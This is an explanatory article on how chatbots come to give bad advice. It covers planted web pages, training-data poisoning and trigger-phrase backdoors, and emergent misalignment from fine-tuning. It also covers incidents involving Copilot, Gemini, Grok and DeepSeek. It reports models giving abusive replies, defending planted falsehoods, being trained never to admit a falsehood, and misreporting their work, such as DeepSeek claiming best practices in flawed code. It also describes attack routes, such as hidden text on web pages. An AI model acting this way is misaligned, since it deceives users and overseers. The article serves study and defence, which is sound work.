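NPR reports that Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich has also found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often where dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Publishing accurate pages is therefore one remedy. Blocking individual sites has had more limited success. The Decoder reports that Copilot stopped quoting Pravda's websites in March 2025 but later cited the network's posts on the Russian social platform VK instead. In a NewsGuard audit that year, six of ten chatbots, including Copilot, repeated a fabricated story about the speaker of Moldova's parliament.

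After NPR shared its failed searches with Microsoft, Bing stopped producing AI summaries for them. Google said it had also updated some of its responses. Those answers are fixed, but as with counting the r's in "strawberry", only testing with new questions can show whether the underlying weakness is gone.

None of these tests measured what happens when a user corrects the false answer. Mike Caulfield, who studies digital literacy at the University of Washington, told NPR that chatbots usually do better if he asks them to look at the evidence and sources again. Asking again repaired none of Qwen's errors in Tran's trivia test, but Qwen had only its weights and the conversation to draw on, whereas a chatbot with web search can find pages it missed the first time. Caulfield's advice comes from experience rather than a controlled comparison, and it should work least well when the planted page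 is the only one the chatbot can find.

### Does it matter how a false claim is written?

A planted page also has to seem reliable enough for the model to use. In the *Lancet Digital Health* study of medical misinformation, models accepted about 9% of casually written claims and 46% of those in hospital notes. This suggests that writing in a professional style helps, although the two groups differed in more than style.

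The casual claims were health myths from Reddit and similar forums. Mount Sinai, the New York hospital system whose researchers led the study, says in its announcement, *Can Medical AI Lie?*, that the clinical claims were recommendations the team made up and inserted into real discharge notes. One advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. The two sets contained different claims, although Live Science describes the comparison as "the exact same claim" in two styles.

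Another possible explanation is that models saw rebuttals of popular health myths in training, while nobody has had reason to rebut a sentence that a doctor invented for an experiment. A false recommendation in a real discharge note is also surrounded by accurate medical detail. The study's third set of claims also suggests that style does not explain everything. The models accepted few of the false claims in this set of 300 short clinical scenarios, which physicians had written or checked.

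Some of the study's other results suggest that presentation matters. The researchers also presented each claim with various kinds of bad argument. Saying that everybody believed the claim reduced acceptance from about a third to about an eighth, whereas appealing to authority increased it. The basic prompt also asked the models to identify false or made-up medical information, which should have made them less likely to accept the claims.

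Size made a difference as well. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights accepted more than 45% of the false claims on average, and those with more than 30 billion typically accepted less than 25%. (Mount Sinai's announcement mentions nine models and over a million prompts. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) gives the number of models as 20, as does Live Science, which puts the prompts at 3.4 million.)

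The researchers placed the false claims directly in the prompt, so the study doesn't show how often a chatbot would find and choose such text on the web. If the result holds there, a false installation guide laid out like a manufacturer's manual would be more likely to mislead a chatbot than the same advice in a forum post. People also judge documents partly by how official they look, so users should be wary of such a guide too.

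### Which technical advice is exposed

Much of a chatbot's everyday safety advice is probably hard to change by planting web pages. Electrical codes, manufacturers and many tutorials agree that 14-gauge copper cable needs a 15-amp breaker, and poison centres widely warn about hemlock. A chatbot can still get these facts wrong, but a single false page would have to compete with accurate pages in search results and with what the model learned in training.

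Germain advises people to trust chatbots more on common knowledge than on product recommendations, local businesses or anything new. The same distinction applies to technical questions. Someone might ask how to install a heater that came out last month, what an error code on a discontinued machine means, whether a little-known sealant is safe near drinking water, or what a small town's building rules require. Many such questions may have only one reliable source, such as a manual or a local regulation, and it may be offline or hard to find. Waterline's question about electrodes was similar because only specialists had written about it, though nobody suggests that anyone planted the misleading figures.

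The main source for a chatbot's answer may be a company that profits from it. The manufacturer of a new product usually knows the most about it and has the strongest reason to play down its risks. Germain mentions an unnamed study in which about 44% of ChatGPT's answers to questions about the best product of some kind cited a blog post where a company ranked itself first. He also found reviews of a medical product that relied on a fake study the company had put online. This is the closest case here to planted unsafe technical advice, but he does not say in the interview what the product was or whether anyone was harmed, and a false claim that a product works is different from dangerous instructions for using it.

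Dangerous advice has reached users from web pages that nobody wrote to deceive a chatbot. In 2024 Google's AI Overviews suggested adding glue to pizza to stop the cheese sliding off, and eating at least one small rock a day. The first suggestion came from an old joke on Reddit and the second from *The Onion*, a satirical news site. Someone who wanted to cause harm could publish dangerous advice in the same way, but the hoaxes, sales pitches and propaganda described here had other aims. A company gains nothing from harming its customers, so unsafe advice seems more likely to come from a seller leaving out a warning than from a deliberate attempt to cause harm.

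The usual ways of checking an answer work less well against a planted page. The chatbot can find the page again in a new chat or in a temporary chat without memories. A second chatbot may find it too, as Gemini and ChatGPT presumably both found Germain's article, but Claude's answer shows that asking one can still be worthwhile.

Chatbots often link to the pages they used, so a planted page can leave a trace that a saved memory or an altered weight may not. The linked pages don't always support the answer. NPR cites research from Washington University in St. Louis, which found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews. But a user who opens the link can see who wrote the page and what they sell. In the generator case, it helps to check whether anyone other than the seller, such as the electricity company or the authority that enforces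 the wiring rules, gives the same instructions.

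## Poisoned training data and harmful fine-tuning

A planted web page affects a chatbot's answer only when the chatbot finds the page in a search. If a developer collects the same page as training data, it can affect answers for much longer, because it helps to set the model's weights. In several experiments, researchers have poisoned models in this way or fine-tuned them on bad advice. Most of these experiments did not include a user correcting the model afterwards, though one related study came close to doing so.

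### How a false sentence changes the weights

During training, a model predicts each token of a text, and software compares the prediction with the token that actually comes next. Suppose a training document claims that a circuit with 14-gauge copper cable needs a 30-amp breaker. On reaching the number, the model gives "15" a probability of 90% and "30" a probability of 2%. The usual measure of error, called the loss, is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability of the token that actually follows. Here the loss is 3.91, compared with 0.11 if the document had said 15. The software then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the loss:

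new weight = old weight − *η* × (rate at which the loss rises with that weight)

The learning rate, *η*, is small, so training on one sentence barely changes the model. But the adjustment makes "30" a little more likely after similar words, and the weights contain no separate record of which document caused it.

Over many documents, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the text. If 95 documents give 15 amps and five give 30, the model should come to give "30" a probability of about 5%. A model that always picks the most probable token would still answer correctly, while one that picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities would be wrong about one time in twenty. If only five documents mention a subject and all five are false, the model has nothing else to learn from. This is a simplification, since models also generalise from related text and developers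 filter what they collect, but it suggests that training, like web search, is vulnerable on subjects with little reliable text.

Opening a new chat, clearing the memory or turning off search does not change the weights. Turning search off protects against a planted page, but if the weights are poisoned, it may be better to turn search on because the chatbot might find a reliable page. In Tran's trivia tests, a sentence containing the answer corrected most ordinary errors, but a planted error might be harder to correct if many training documents supported it.

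### Medical misinformation in a public training set

Alber, Yang and colleagues tested this kind of poisoning in a January 2025 *Nature Medicine* study. They simulated an attack on The Pile, a public collection of text often used to train language models. According to the technology news site TechSpot, they chose 60 topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. About 4.5% of the documents in The Pile dealt with these topics. The team used GPT-3.5 to write medical misinformation, inserted it into copies of The Pile, and trained models on those copies.

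In the first versions, misinformation replaced 0.5% or 1% of the material on one of the three fields. These models were more likely to give misinformation about the targeted topics, and they also produced more harmful content on other medical subjects. When the team reduced the amount of misinformation to only 0.001% of the training data, more than 7% of the model's answers still contained incorrect information.

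That 7% is a second-hand figure, and the poison may account for only part of it, because models trained on clean text also make medical mistakes. TechSpot doesn't report how many the study's clean models made. NYU Langone, the medical centre whose neurosurgeon Eric Oermann led the research, calls the increase in the risk of medical harm at this dose significant but does not give its size.

The study did not poison a chatbot that the public uses. TechSpot describes altered copies of The Pile, and AHRQ's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary by an American government health agency, describes a simulated attack on a training dataset. NYU Langone claims that the team injected misinformation into popular models "such as GPT-4 and LlaMA 2", but this can't be right for GPT-4, because OpenAI controls its training data.

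TechSpot mentions Meta's LLaMA 2 only in a cost estimate. Attacking the version with 70 billion weights, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. The articles would total 20 million tokens, or 500 each. The attacker would also have to get them into the training data. NYU Langone describes how the team hid fake articles in parts of a web page that visitors can't see but a program collecting training data might copy. One was an invented study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia. The estimate doesn't account for the chance that a developer's filters would remove such articles. Carew, who reviewed the study for JournalFeed, considers the use of a single training dataset a significant limitation.

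The poisoned models scored about as well as the clean ones on five standard medical benchmarks. Good scores can't rule out poisoning on a few subjects, because the benchmarks cover so many. If one question in twenty is about a poisoned topic, and the poison makes the model wrong on an extra 7% of those, the model's score falls by only 0.35 percentage points.

The team also tried to repair the poisoned models with different prompts and with instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow instructions. According to TechSpot, neither reduced the effect of the poison. Changing the prompt is the closest the study came to testing a user's correction, but a prompt written in advance for every question gives the model much less information than a patient who points out that thalidomide causes birth defects. Neither TechSpot nor NYU Langone mentions anyone giving a poisoned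 model the right answer.

The researchers had more success checking the answers. Their filter picks out the medical terms in an answer and compares the claims about them with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships, for example between a drug and the diseases it treats. According to NYU Langone, the filter caught 91.9% of the harmful content that the poisoned models produced. Its usefulness also depends on how many sound answers it flags by mistake, which this figure doesn't measure.

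Such a filter should work whether the error comes from the weights, a saved memory or a hidden instruction, because it examines only the answer. A filter for wiring advice could compare breaker sizes with the tables in the electrical code. But someone would first have to build a reliable database to cover a new product or a small town's building rules.

### 250 documents and a trigger phrase

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured the amount of poisoned training data as a number of documents instead of a percentage of the dataset. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, planted backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the model's input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase.

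The main experiment used 72 models trained from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The training text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. If the attack worked, the model would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

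The researchers measured gibberish by its perplexity. This is the inverse of the average token probability, which Jiang and colleagues first used as a measure of confidence. A perplexity of 50 means that the text was as hard to predict as if each token had been picked at random from 50 equally likely ones. The researchers counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 poisoned documents, it rose by more than 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but they were no better protected. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens for a model with 13 billion weights.

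The team also tested two other behaviours.

| Planted behaviour after the trigger | How the team planted it | Models | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Training from scratch | 600 million to 13 billion weights | 250 documents worked at every size |
| A switch from English to German | Further training of a half-trained model | Pythia, 6.9 billion weights | Worked almost every time, then faded slowly under clean training |
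| Compliance with harmful requests the model would otherwise refuse | Fine-tuning | Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo | The number of poisoned examples mattered most, even with 100 times more clean data |

None of these behaviours is plausible bad advice. A user who gets gibberish can see that something is wrong and won't act on it. In the third experiment, the model helps with a request it should refuse, rather than misleading someone who asks an innocent question.

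The figure of 250 documents may not apply to false technical advice. A made-up trigger phrase appears nowhere in the clean text, so adding more clean text does not contradict what the model has learned about it. A false claim about 14-gauge cable is contradicted by every accurate page on the subject, and a larger training set will usually contain more of those pages. If the number of documents needed to plant a false claim stayed the same as training sets grew, the estimate of 40,000 articles for LLaMA 2 would be far too high. But Souly and colleagues did not test such claims, and they leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data.

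An attacker could combine the two methods by choosing an ordinary trigger, such as a product name, and planting a wrong instruction after it. The trigger in the user's first question would still be in the context when the user objected, so it could also affect the second answer. Rewording the question in a new chat might avoid the trigger. A change in the answer would then distinguish the backdoor from a false claim the model had learned in general, which should survive rewording. This is speculation, because the main experiment measured only how a model continued a piece of text and did not test correction.

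The poisoned models were also less finished than a commercial chatbot. Some planted behaviours have survived later safety training in other experiments, but Souly and colleagues consider the evidence inconclusive and did not test this. They acknowledge that they have not demonstrated an attack from start to finish.

### Fine-tuning on bad code and bad advice

Fine-tuning uses far fewer examples than the original training, so each one can have more influence. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) reported that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also began to behave badly on unrelated subjects. *Nature* published an extended study in January 2026.

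In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, with answers that each contained a security flaw and gave no warning about it. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests. The researchers also asked it eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, 20% of the time, compared with 0% before fine-tuning. The rate was about 50% with GPT-4.1, a later model. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

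The same code did not have this effect when the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class about security. Secure code didn't cause it either. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the intent the examples imply matters, not only their content. An assistant that secretly gives its user flawed code seems malicious, and the model may learn to behave maliciously too.

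Turner and colleagues followed this up by fine-tuning models on three datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice on extreme sports. One of the medical examples, reprinted in *Nature*, is advice that a parent give vinegar to a child who has swallowed bleach. The fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) covers subjects closer to everyday technical advice, including health, car maintenance and science. The researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each subject and give each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The subtly wrong answers contained more technical detail. Fine-tuning on either kind of wrong answer made GPT-4o misaligned, and the subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect. After being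 fine-tuned on wrong advice about car maintenance, the model suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

These rates measure how far bad behaviour spreads beyond the subject of the training, not how often the models give wrong advice on that subject. Wang and colleagues count an answer as misaligned only if it shows malicious intent or promotes something illegal or unethical, so an honest mistake about a breaker would not count. Wrong advice on the trained subject matters more to someone asking about wiring, because a model trained on thousands of wrong answers about a subject can learn to give more of them.

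The spread to other subjects also depends on what else is in the fine-tuning data. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, 25% wrong answers were enough to cause it when the subject was health, but code required 75%. In *Activation Oracles*, the fine-tuning data combined bad advice with an equal amount of ordinary chat.

| Fine-tuning data | Model | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | GPT-4o | 20% |
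| Insecure code | GPT-4.1 | About 50% |
| Bad medical, financial or sports advice | Open models of various sizes | Up to 40% |
| Half risky financial advice, half ordinary chat | Qwen3-8B | 18% |
| Half bad medical advice, half ordinary chat | Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B | Negligible |

The 18% was the only substantial result among the six models in *Activation Oracles* (2025). The rows differ in model size and other ways besides the mixture, but the results suggest that a company that adds some bad advice to a large, varied set of examples may see no obvious change in the model's character, though its advice may still be unsound. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that even where the effect is clear, it varies from question to question.

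Training a model to behave well beforehand did not prevent misalignment. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) first trained four models on different kinds of text about AI, one of which was meant to encourage good behaviour, and then fine-tuned each model on the three sets of bad advice. All four became misaligned.

Fine-tuning can also do harm when no one intends it. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model on false versions of 12 recent events for which the model strongly preferred the true outcome. One set of examples included instructions to give the false outcome and never admit that it was false, and training on this set made the model misaligned. The paper notes that developers routinely fine-tune models on new facts that contradict what they learned earlier. The model can't distinguish a true update of this kind from a falsehood.

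The instruction never to admit the falsehood comes close to training a model to persist. An attacker who wanted a chatbot to defend bad advice could go further and write training examples in which a user objects and the assistant keeps to its wrong answer. The experiments on insecure code and bad advice can't show whether such training is needed, because they scored answers to set questions and no user corrected the models. A model that has learned to act like a malicious adviser might defend its advice without further training, or it might give way as soon as someone objects.

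### Who could do this

A chatbot's developer can fine-tune it on any data, and so can a company that downloads an open model and publishes an adapted version under its own name. Some developers also let customers fine-tune commercial models through an online service, which is how Souly and colleagues planted their backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo. The customer can build a chatbot on the modified copy, but ordinary ChatGPT users still get OpenAI's own version.

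An outsider would have to get bad examples into someone else's fine-tuning data. Companies often buy this data from contractors, and Souly and colleagues suggest that an attacker could infiltrate a contractor, though they note that researchers have studied this route less than poisoned web pages. Wang and colleagues write that wrong but innocent-looking answers might get past safeguards that look for malicious data. For example, a reviewer may not recognize a file of wrong car-maintenance tips as an attack, especially if the reviewer isn't a mechanic.

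People who only chat with ChatGPT, publish web pages or write hidden instructions as operators can't fine-tune it. But almost anyone can publish a web page that a developer might collect for the original training, though it would be one among billions. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would poison about 0.27% of one widely used training set. That share is 270 times the smallest dose of medical misinformation in the *Nature Medicine* study, though the estimate describes a possible attack, not one that has happened.

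### Arguing with a model that has learned a falsehood

*Believe It or Not* (2025), the closest test of correction, trained models on invented documents that treated a false claim as true, then had a second model argue against the claim. The trained models mostly kept to the falsehood through a four-turn debate, while models that were given the claim only in their prompt often gave it up. Training was less effective at planting egregiously false claims.

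This counts as persistence, and it shows that false material can produce such behaviour without any instruction to resist correction. But the researchers trained their models on many documents supporting a single claim. A third party who planted a few pages on the web would have much less influence, and accurate pages would contradict the planted ones.

The trained models' beliefs seem to have been harder to correct than the ordinary errors of Tran's models, most of which disappeared when the user stated the right answer. The comparison is weak because Tran used short trivia questions and different models. A better test would plant some errors in a model, collect others that it makes anyway, and correct both kinds in the same words. If the model dropped both kinds equally often, a user could not tell a planted error from an ordinary one by arguing about it.

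Asking the model about its sources may not help either. The original model rated the invented documents on most subjects as highly likely to be machine-made. After training, each model rated the documents about its own false claim as more realistic. A poisoned chatbot might therefore defend both the claim and the documents it came from. A chatbot from a different developer could give the same wrong answer if both developers had collected the same poisoned pages.

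### Finding and repairing the damage

A developer can look inside a model for signs of harmful training. Wang and colleagues used a program that breaks GPT-4o's internal activity into about 2.1 million components, and compared the components' activity before and after fine-tuning on wrong answers. One component is most active on text by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models made those answers rarer.

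This component also served as an early warning, since its activity rose when only 5% of the code or health examples were bad, even though the models' answers still showed no misalignment. Users can't apply the method because it requires access to the model's internal activity and a version of the model from before the suspect training. It might also miss a few false facts about breakers in otherwise good data, since these wouldn't necessarily make the model behave like a malicious character.

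Epifano (2026) reports in *Correct, Don't Delete* that correcting bad training data works better than deleting it. He fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on a mixture of bad medical advice and ordinary chat. Deleting a quarter of the bad examples had little measurable effect, but replacing them with correct answers to the same questions reduced the rate of misaligned answers by about a third and improved the model's answers to new medical questions. If the model had already learned the bad advice, a short round of training on medical corrections helped more than the same amount of training on ordinary chat. The corrections did not have to cover the same questions as the bad advice.

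Supplying the right answer also worked best in Tran's conversations, but the resemblance is loose, because Epifano changed the weights.

Wang and colleagues reversed most of the damage from insecure code with even less data. After retraining on 120 examples of secure code, the misaligned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.1% of the time. The same number of correct health answers reduced the rate to 0.5%, although they had nothing to do with code. But the model retrained on health answers was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Likewise, retraining a poisoned chatbot on good general examples might stop it from talking about enslaving humans but not from recommending the wrong breaker sizes. The developer would have to test it on wiring to find those errors.

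## Four incidents in which manipulation was suspected

The researchers who poisoned models in these experiments knew exactly what they had changed, but when a commercial chatbot behaves alarmingly, outsiders have to infer the cause from its replies. In four incidents between February 2024 and November 2025, people suspected that somebody had manipulated a chatbot or trained it to misbehave. Only the last, about insecure code, concerns technical advice. The other three involve abuse and politics, but they show what kind of evidence can establish a cause.

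### Copilot and the emojis

In February 2024 users posted conversations in which Copilot, Microsoft's successor to the Bing chatbot, became hostile. *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot* (Davalos and Bass, 2024) describes a Reddit user who claimed to have post-traumatic stress disorder and asked Copilot to avoid emojis because they caused "extreme pain". Copilot used one, apologised, did it three more times, and told the user that it didn't care whether they lived or died. Colin Fraser, a data scientist, shared a reply that first discouraged him from suicide and then undercut its own reassurance.

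Microsoft said the replies came from a small number of prompts that users had "intentionally crafted to bypass our safety systems". Fraser denied using any trick. Davalos and Bass call the alleged technique prompt injection, but Microsoft was accusing the users, not a third party.

Gizmodo's *Microsoft's Copilot AI Calls Itself the Joker and Suggests a User Self-Harm* reviews Fraser's whole conversation and finds some support for both sides. In one message he asked more than two dozen questions, apparently to confuse the chatbot. In another he implied that Copilot had already identified itself as the Joker, although he had never asked about the character. But Copilot misbehaved from the start. Fraser had asked it not to use emojis, and all six of its replies contained them.

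Jacob Roach, a reporter for Digital Trends, assumed that the Reddit screenshots were fake until he tried the prompt himself. In *'Take this as a threat'*, he describes 20 or more attempts in Copilot's Creative mode, which used a lot of emojis. Whenever an emoji slipped into the end of Copilot's first paragraph, the reply turned nasty. Otherwise, Copilot ended the conversation and asked for a new topic. Roach also tried other restrictions, such as a ban on commas, and Copilot handled those surprisingly well.

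His results suggest that Copilot's own slip set off the abuse. Once an emoji had appeared, the context contained a plea and a reply that ignored it, and the model may have continued as if it had ignored the plea on purpose. This mechanism is a guess, but the repeated attempts show that nobody needed an elaborate trick. Microsoft was partly right, since many people, including Roach, were by then using the prompt to make Copilot misbehave, but someone could also sincerely ask a chatbot not to use emojis.

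### Gemini's message to a student

In November 2024, Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old student in Michigan, was using Google's Gemini for homework about the problems of ageing adults when it called him a burden on society and asked him to die. Some users of Reddit and other forums suspected that he had manipulated the chatbot or altered its output, according to CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*. MSPoweruser's *Shocking Google Gemini response tells user to die* mentions a theory that a malicious prompt had come in through Google Docs or a Gem, a customised version of Gemini.

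Reddy denied provoking the reply. He said in CBS News's *Michigan college student who was told to "please die"* that he had used Gemini several times without trouble and was asking how to prevent elder abuse. Google called the message "non-sensical" and said it had taken action to prevent similar ones. It did not answer CBS News's questions about whether anyone could manipulate Gemini into such a reply. Google told Information Age, an Australian technology publication, that the message appeared to be an isolated incident and that it was still investigating.

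Reddy's sister had posted a link to the conversation, which is better evidence than a screenshot because other people can read the messages that led up to the threat, though not necessarily the rest of Gemini's context. Google also told Information Age that it was stopping people from sharing the conversation further or continuing it, to protect users. This was a reasonable precaution, but it would prevent outsiders from resuming the conversation to see what Gemini did next.

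Niusha Shafiabady, an academic at the Australian Catholic University who spoke to Information Age, thought Gemini had failed to answer the question and instead produced text based on the conversation's negative theme. That explanation is plausible but untested. An ordinary but very rare failure seems more likely than an attack, because nobody has presented any planted text, and a chatbot with so many users will occasionally produce even very rare outputs. Google could check its records for injected text, but neither of its statements gave a cause.

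### Grok and South Africa

For several hours on 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok answered unrelated questions on the social network X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, the questions included how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service and what a baseball player had earned. The broadcaster CNBC got the same kind of reply when it questioned Grok.

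Grok's behaviour looked like steering from the beginning, because it returned to one subject whatever the question, and it started and stopped suddenly. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* cites two computer scientists who suspected a change to Grok's hidden instructions, which is the quickest way to alter a chatbot's output. But a fixation can have other causes. Anthropic had earlier released a demonstration version of Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge because its researchers had amplified part of the model's internal activity.

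xAI settled the question the next day. It announced that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the instructions at about 3:15 in the morning, Pacific time, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes the company's admission that the change had bypassed its review process, and its promise to stop employees from changing the instructions without review. This points to an insider, though xAI did not name anyone. Platformer notes that xAI's owner, Elon Musk, often shares similar claims about South Africa, but that doesn't show who made the change.

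Grok told CNBC that nobody had programmed it to promote the subject, but it told the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci that someone had changed its instructions, and it gave her the alleged text. xAI's statement later supported the second account, but until then users had no good reason to believe either one.

Two months later, xAI traced the cause of a separate failure more precisely. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler. Musk first said it had been "too compliant to user prompts". According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI then found that an update had reintroduced outdated instructions, which were active for 16 hours. Its engineers ran ablations, tests that remove parts of a system to see which ones matter, and identified three passages that told Grok not to fear offending people, to reflect the tone of the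 post it was answering, and to reply like a human. Users' posts did influence the replies, as Musk had said, but partly because the instructions told Grok to match their tone.

After the May incident, xAI had promised to publish Grok's instructions, which should have let outsiders look for such passages. Willison noticed that the sentence about offending people was not in the published history.

### DeepSeek-R1 and code for Tibet

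The American security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, a large model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and found a pattern that no single conversation could have revealed (*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, 2025). Its researchers ran the published weights themselves, so the filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results.

The researchers gave the model 50 programming tasks. Its instructions began "You are a helpful assistant that generates code", and most versions then added a detail about the customer, such as "for an industrial control system based in Tibet". These details had nothing to do with the tasks, so they should not have affected the code. The model attempted each task five times with each of the 121 versions of the instructions, producing 30,250 answers.

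Without any added detail, 19% of DeepSeek's answers contained vulnerable code. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, reports a rate of 16% for a Western open model under the same conditions. For the control system in Tibet, DeepSeek's rate rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, which is easy to misread because it is relative to the original rate. The rate rose by 8.2 percentage points, or 43%, and nearly three quarters of the code for Tibet was not flagged as vulnerable.

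In one example, the model wrote secure code for a PayPal payment task. When the instructions mentioned a financial institution in Tibet, it put secret values directly into the code, handled user data unsafely and produced a program that wasn't valid PHP, the language requested. It still claimed to have followed "PayPal's best practices". In a follow-up test, the researchers asked for a website for a Uyghur community group, and the model built a working site whose administration page anyone could open without logging in. Repeated attempts all had severe flaws, while the flaws in a site for a football fan club were much milder.

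The evidence has some weaknesses. A second model judged the code, and it agreed with a human expert on 91% of a sample of 85 answers. Each version of the instructions produced 250 answers, so 27.2% means 68 insecure ones, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. If the baseline also comes from 250 answers, chance alone would produce a gap this large in about 3% of such comparisons, and the design allowed 120 of them, so the Tibet result alone would be weak evidence. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure, which is more persuasive, although CrowdStrike gives no margins of error and few of the individual rates.

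CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause, but considers it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training the model to comply may have taught it to associate certain names with something bad. Less secure code could then be a side effect, similar to the emergent misalignment that Betley and colleagues produced by fine-tuning.

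The model's refusals support part of this explanation. It declined 45% of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, sometimes after drafting a detailed plan in its reasoning. CrowdStrike ran only the weights, so the refusals must have come from training, but they don't show that anyone intended the flaws in the code the model did write. Earlier CrowdStrike figures reported by Tom's Hardware complicate an explanation specific to China, since the model wrote flawed code in 42.1% of its answers for an Islamic State project. China bans that group, but so do many other countries, and a model could learn to treat it as bad from almost any collection of text.

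The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2025), a Washington think tank, was more alarmed and presented the findings as a sign of growing "adversarial influence and cyber espionage". CrowdStrike's experiment measured neither of these, and it did not test persistence. It also involved no third party, because even deliberate training would have been done by the developer.

| Incident | Suspicion | Most useful evidence | Result |
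|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, February 2024 | Microsoft accused users of tricking it | A full transcript and 20 or more repeated attempts | A simple request was enough, though some users were provoking it |
| Gemini, November 2024 | Forum users suspected manipulation | A shared conversation | Unsettled, with no evidence of an attack |
| Grok, May 2025 | Outside experts suspected changed instructions | xAI's own statement | Confirmed, apparently by an insider |
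| DeepSeek-R1, November 2025 | Some observers suspected hostile intent | 30,250 controlled prompts | An effect of training, probably unintended |

### What persistence reveals by itself

Nobody produced evidence of third-party steering in any of these incidents. The chance that an attack caused an answer that persists after correction depends on how common attacks are, as well as on how steered models behave, so the lack of evidence matters to a user who suspects one.

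Suppose users correct wrong answers in 10 million conversations, and someone has steered the model in 1 in 10,000 of them. Suppose too that a steered model is still wrong after the correction 70% of the time, and an ordinary model 20% of the time. These figures are invented.

| Conversations | Number | Still wrong after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Steered | 1,000 | 700 |
| Ordinary | 9,999,000 | 1,999,800 |

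Of the 2,000,500 conversations in which the model persists, 700 (about 0.035%) are steered. Seeing the model persist therefore makes steering 3.5 times as likely as before, but still very unlikely. Even if steered models persisted every time, the probability would rise only to 0.05%.

The same calculation works for any kind of evidence if it uses odds, the probability of steering divided by the probability of no steering:

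odds afterwards = odds before × (probability of the evidence if steered ÷ probability of the evidence if not)

Here the odds of steering start at 1 to 9,999, and one failed correction multiplies them by 0.7 ÷ 0.2, or 3.5. Further failures add less evidence because an ordinary error that survives one correction is likely to survive the next, as happened with the solvers in Jiang and colleagues' experiment over ten rounds. If 90% of such errors survive again, another failure can multiply the odds by at most 1.1. If the failures were independent, each would multiply the odds by 3.5, and eight in a row would raise the probability of steering to 69%.

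Other evidence can raise the probability of steering much more. Suppose the user finds a saved memory that nobody remembers writing. Suppose also that, among conversations in which the chatbot keeps to its advice after correction, such an entry is 1,000 times more likely in steered conversations than in ordinary ones. The probability of steering then rises from 0.035% to about 26%. The result also depends heavily on the starting assumption about how likely steering is.

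| Share of conversations steered | After persistence | After persistence and the memory entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00035% | 0.35% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.035% | 26% |
| 1 in 100 | 3.4% | 97% |

Someone who has just clicked a suspicious "Summarize with AI" button should start nearer the bottom row. The entry's content also matters. Chatbots save some memories automatically, so an unfamiliar note that the user prefers metric units is weak evidence of manipulation, while an instruction to trust a particular generator company is strong evidence.

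The 70% is the least certain of the invented figures. None of the steering experiments described so far compared how steered and unsteered models respond when corrected on the same errors, and it is unclear whether anyone has done so. If the gap were as large as in the example, between 70% and 20%, about 15 conversations of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting it. A gap between 30% and 20% would take about 300 of each kind. Researchers could use CrowdStrike's setup to collect insecure programs written with and without the mention of Tibet, name the flaw in each, and compare how often the model fixes it.

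### Checks that narrow down the cause

A user who only wants to know which breaker to fit should look in the electrical code or ask an electrician, whatever caused the chatbot's error. The following checks are for finding that cause. Each removes or replaces one possible source of the error.

| Check | What it removes or replaces | Likely source if the error disappears |
|---|---|---|
| New chat | The earlier messages and replies | The old conversation |
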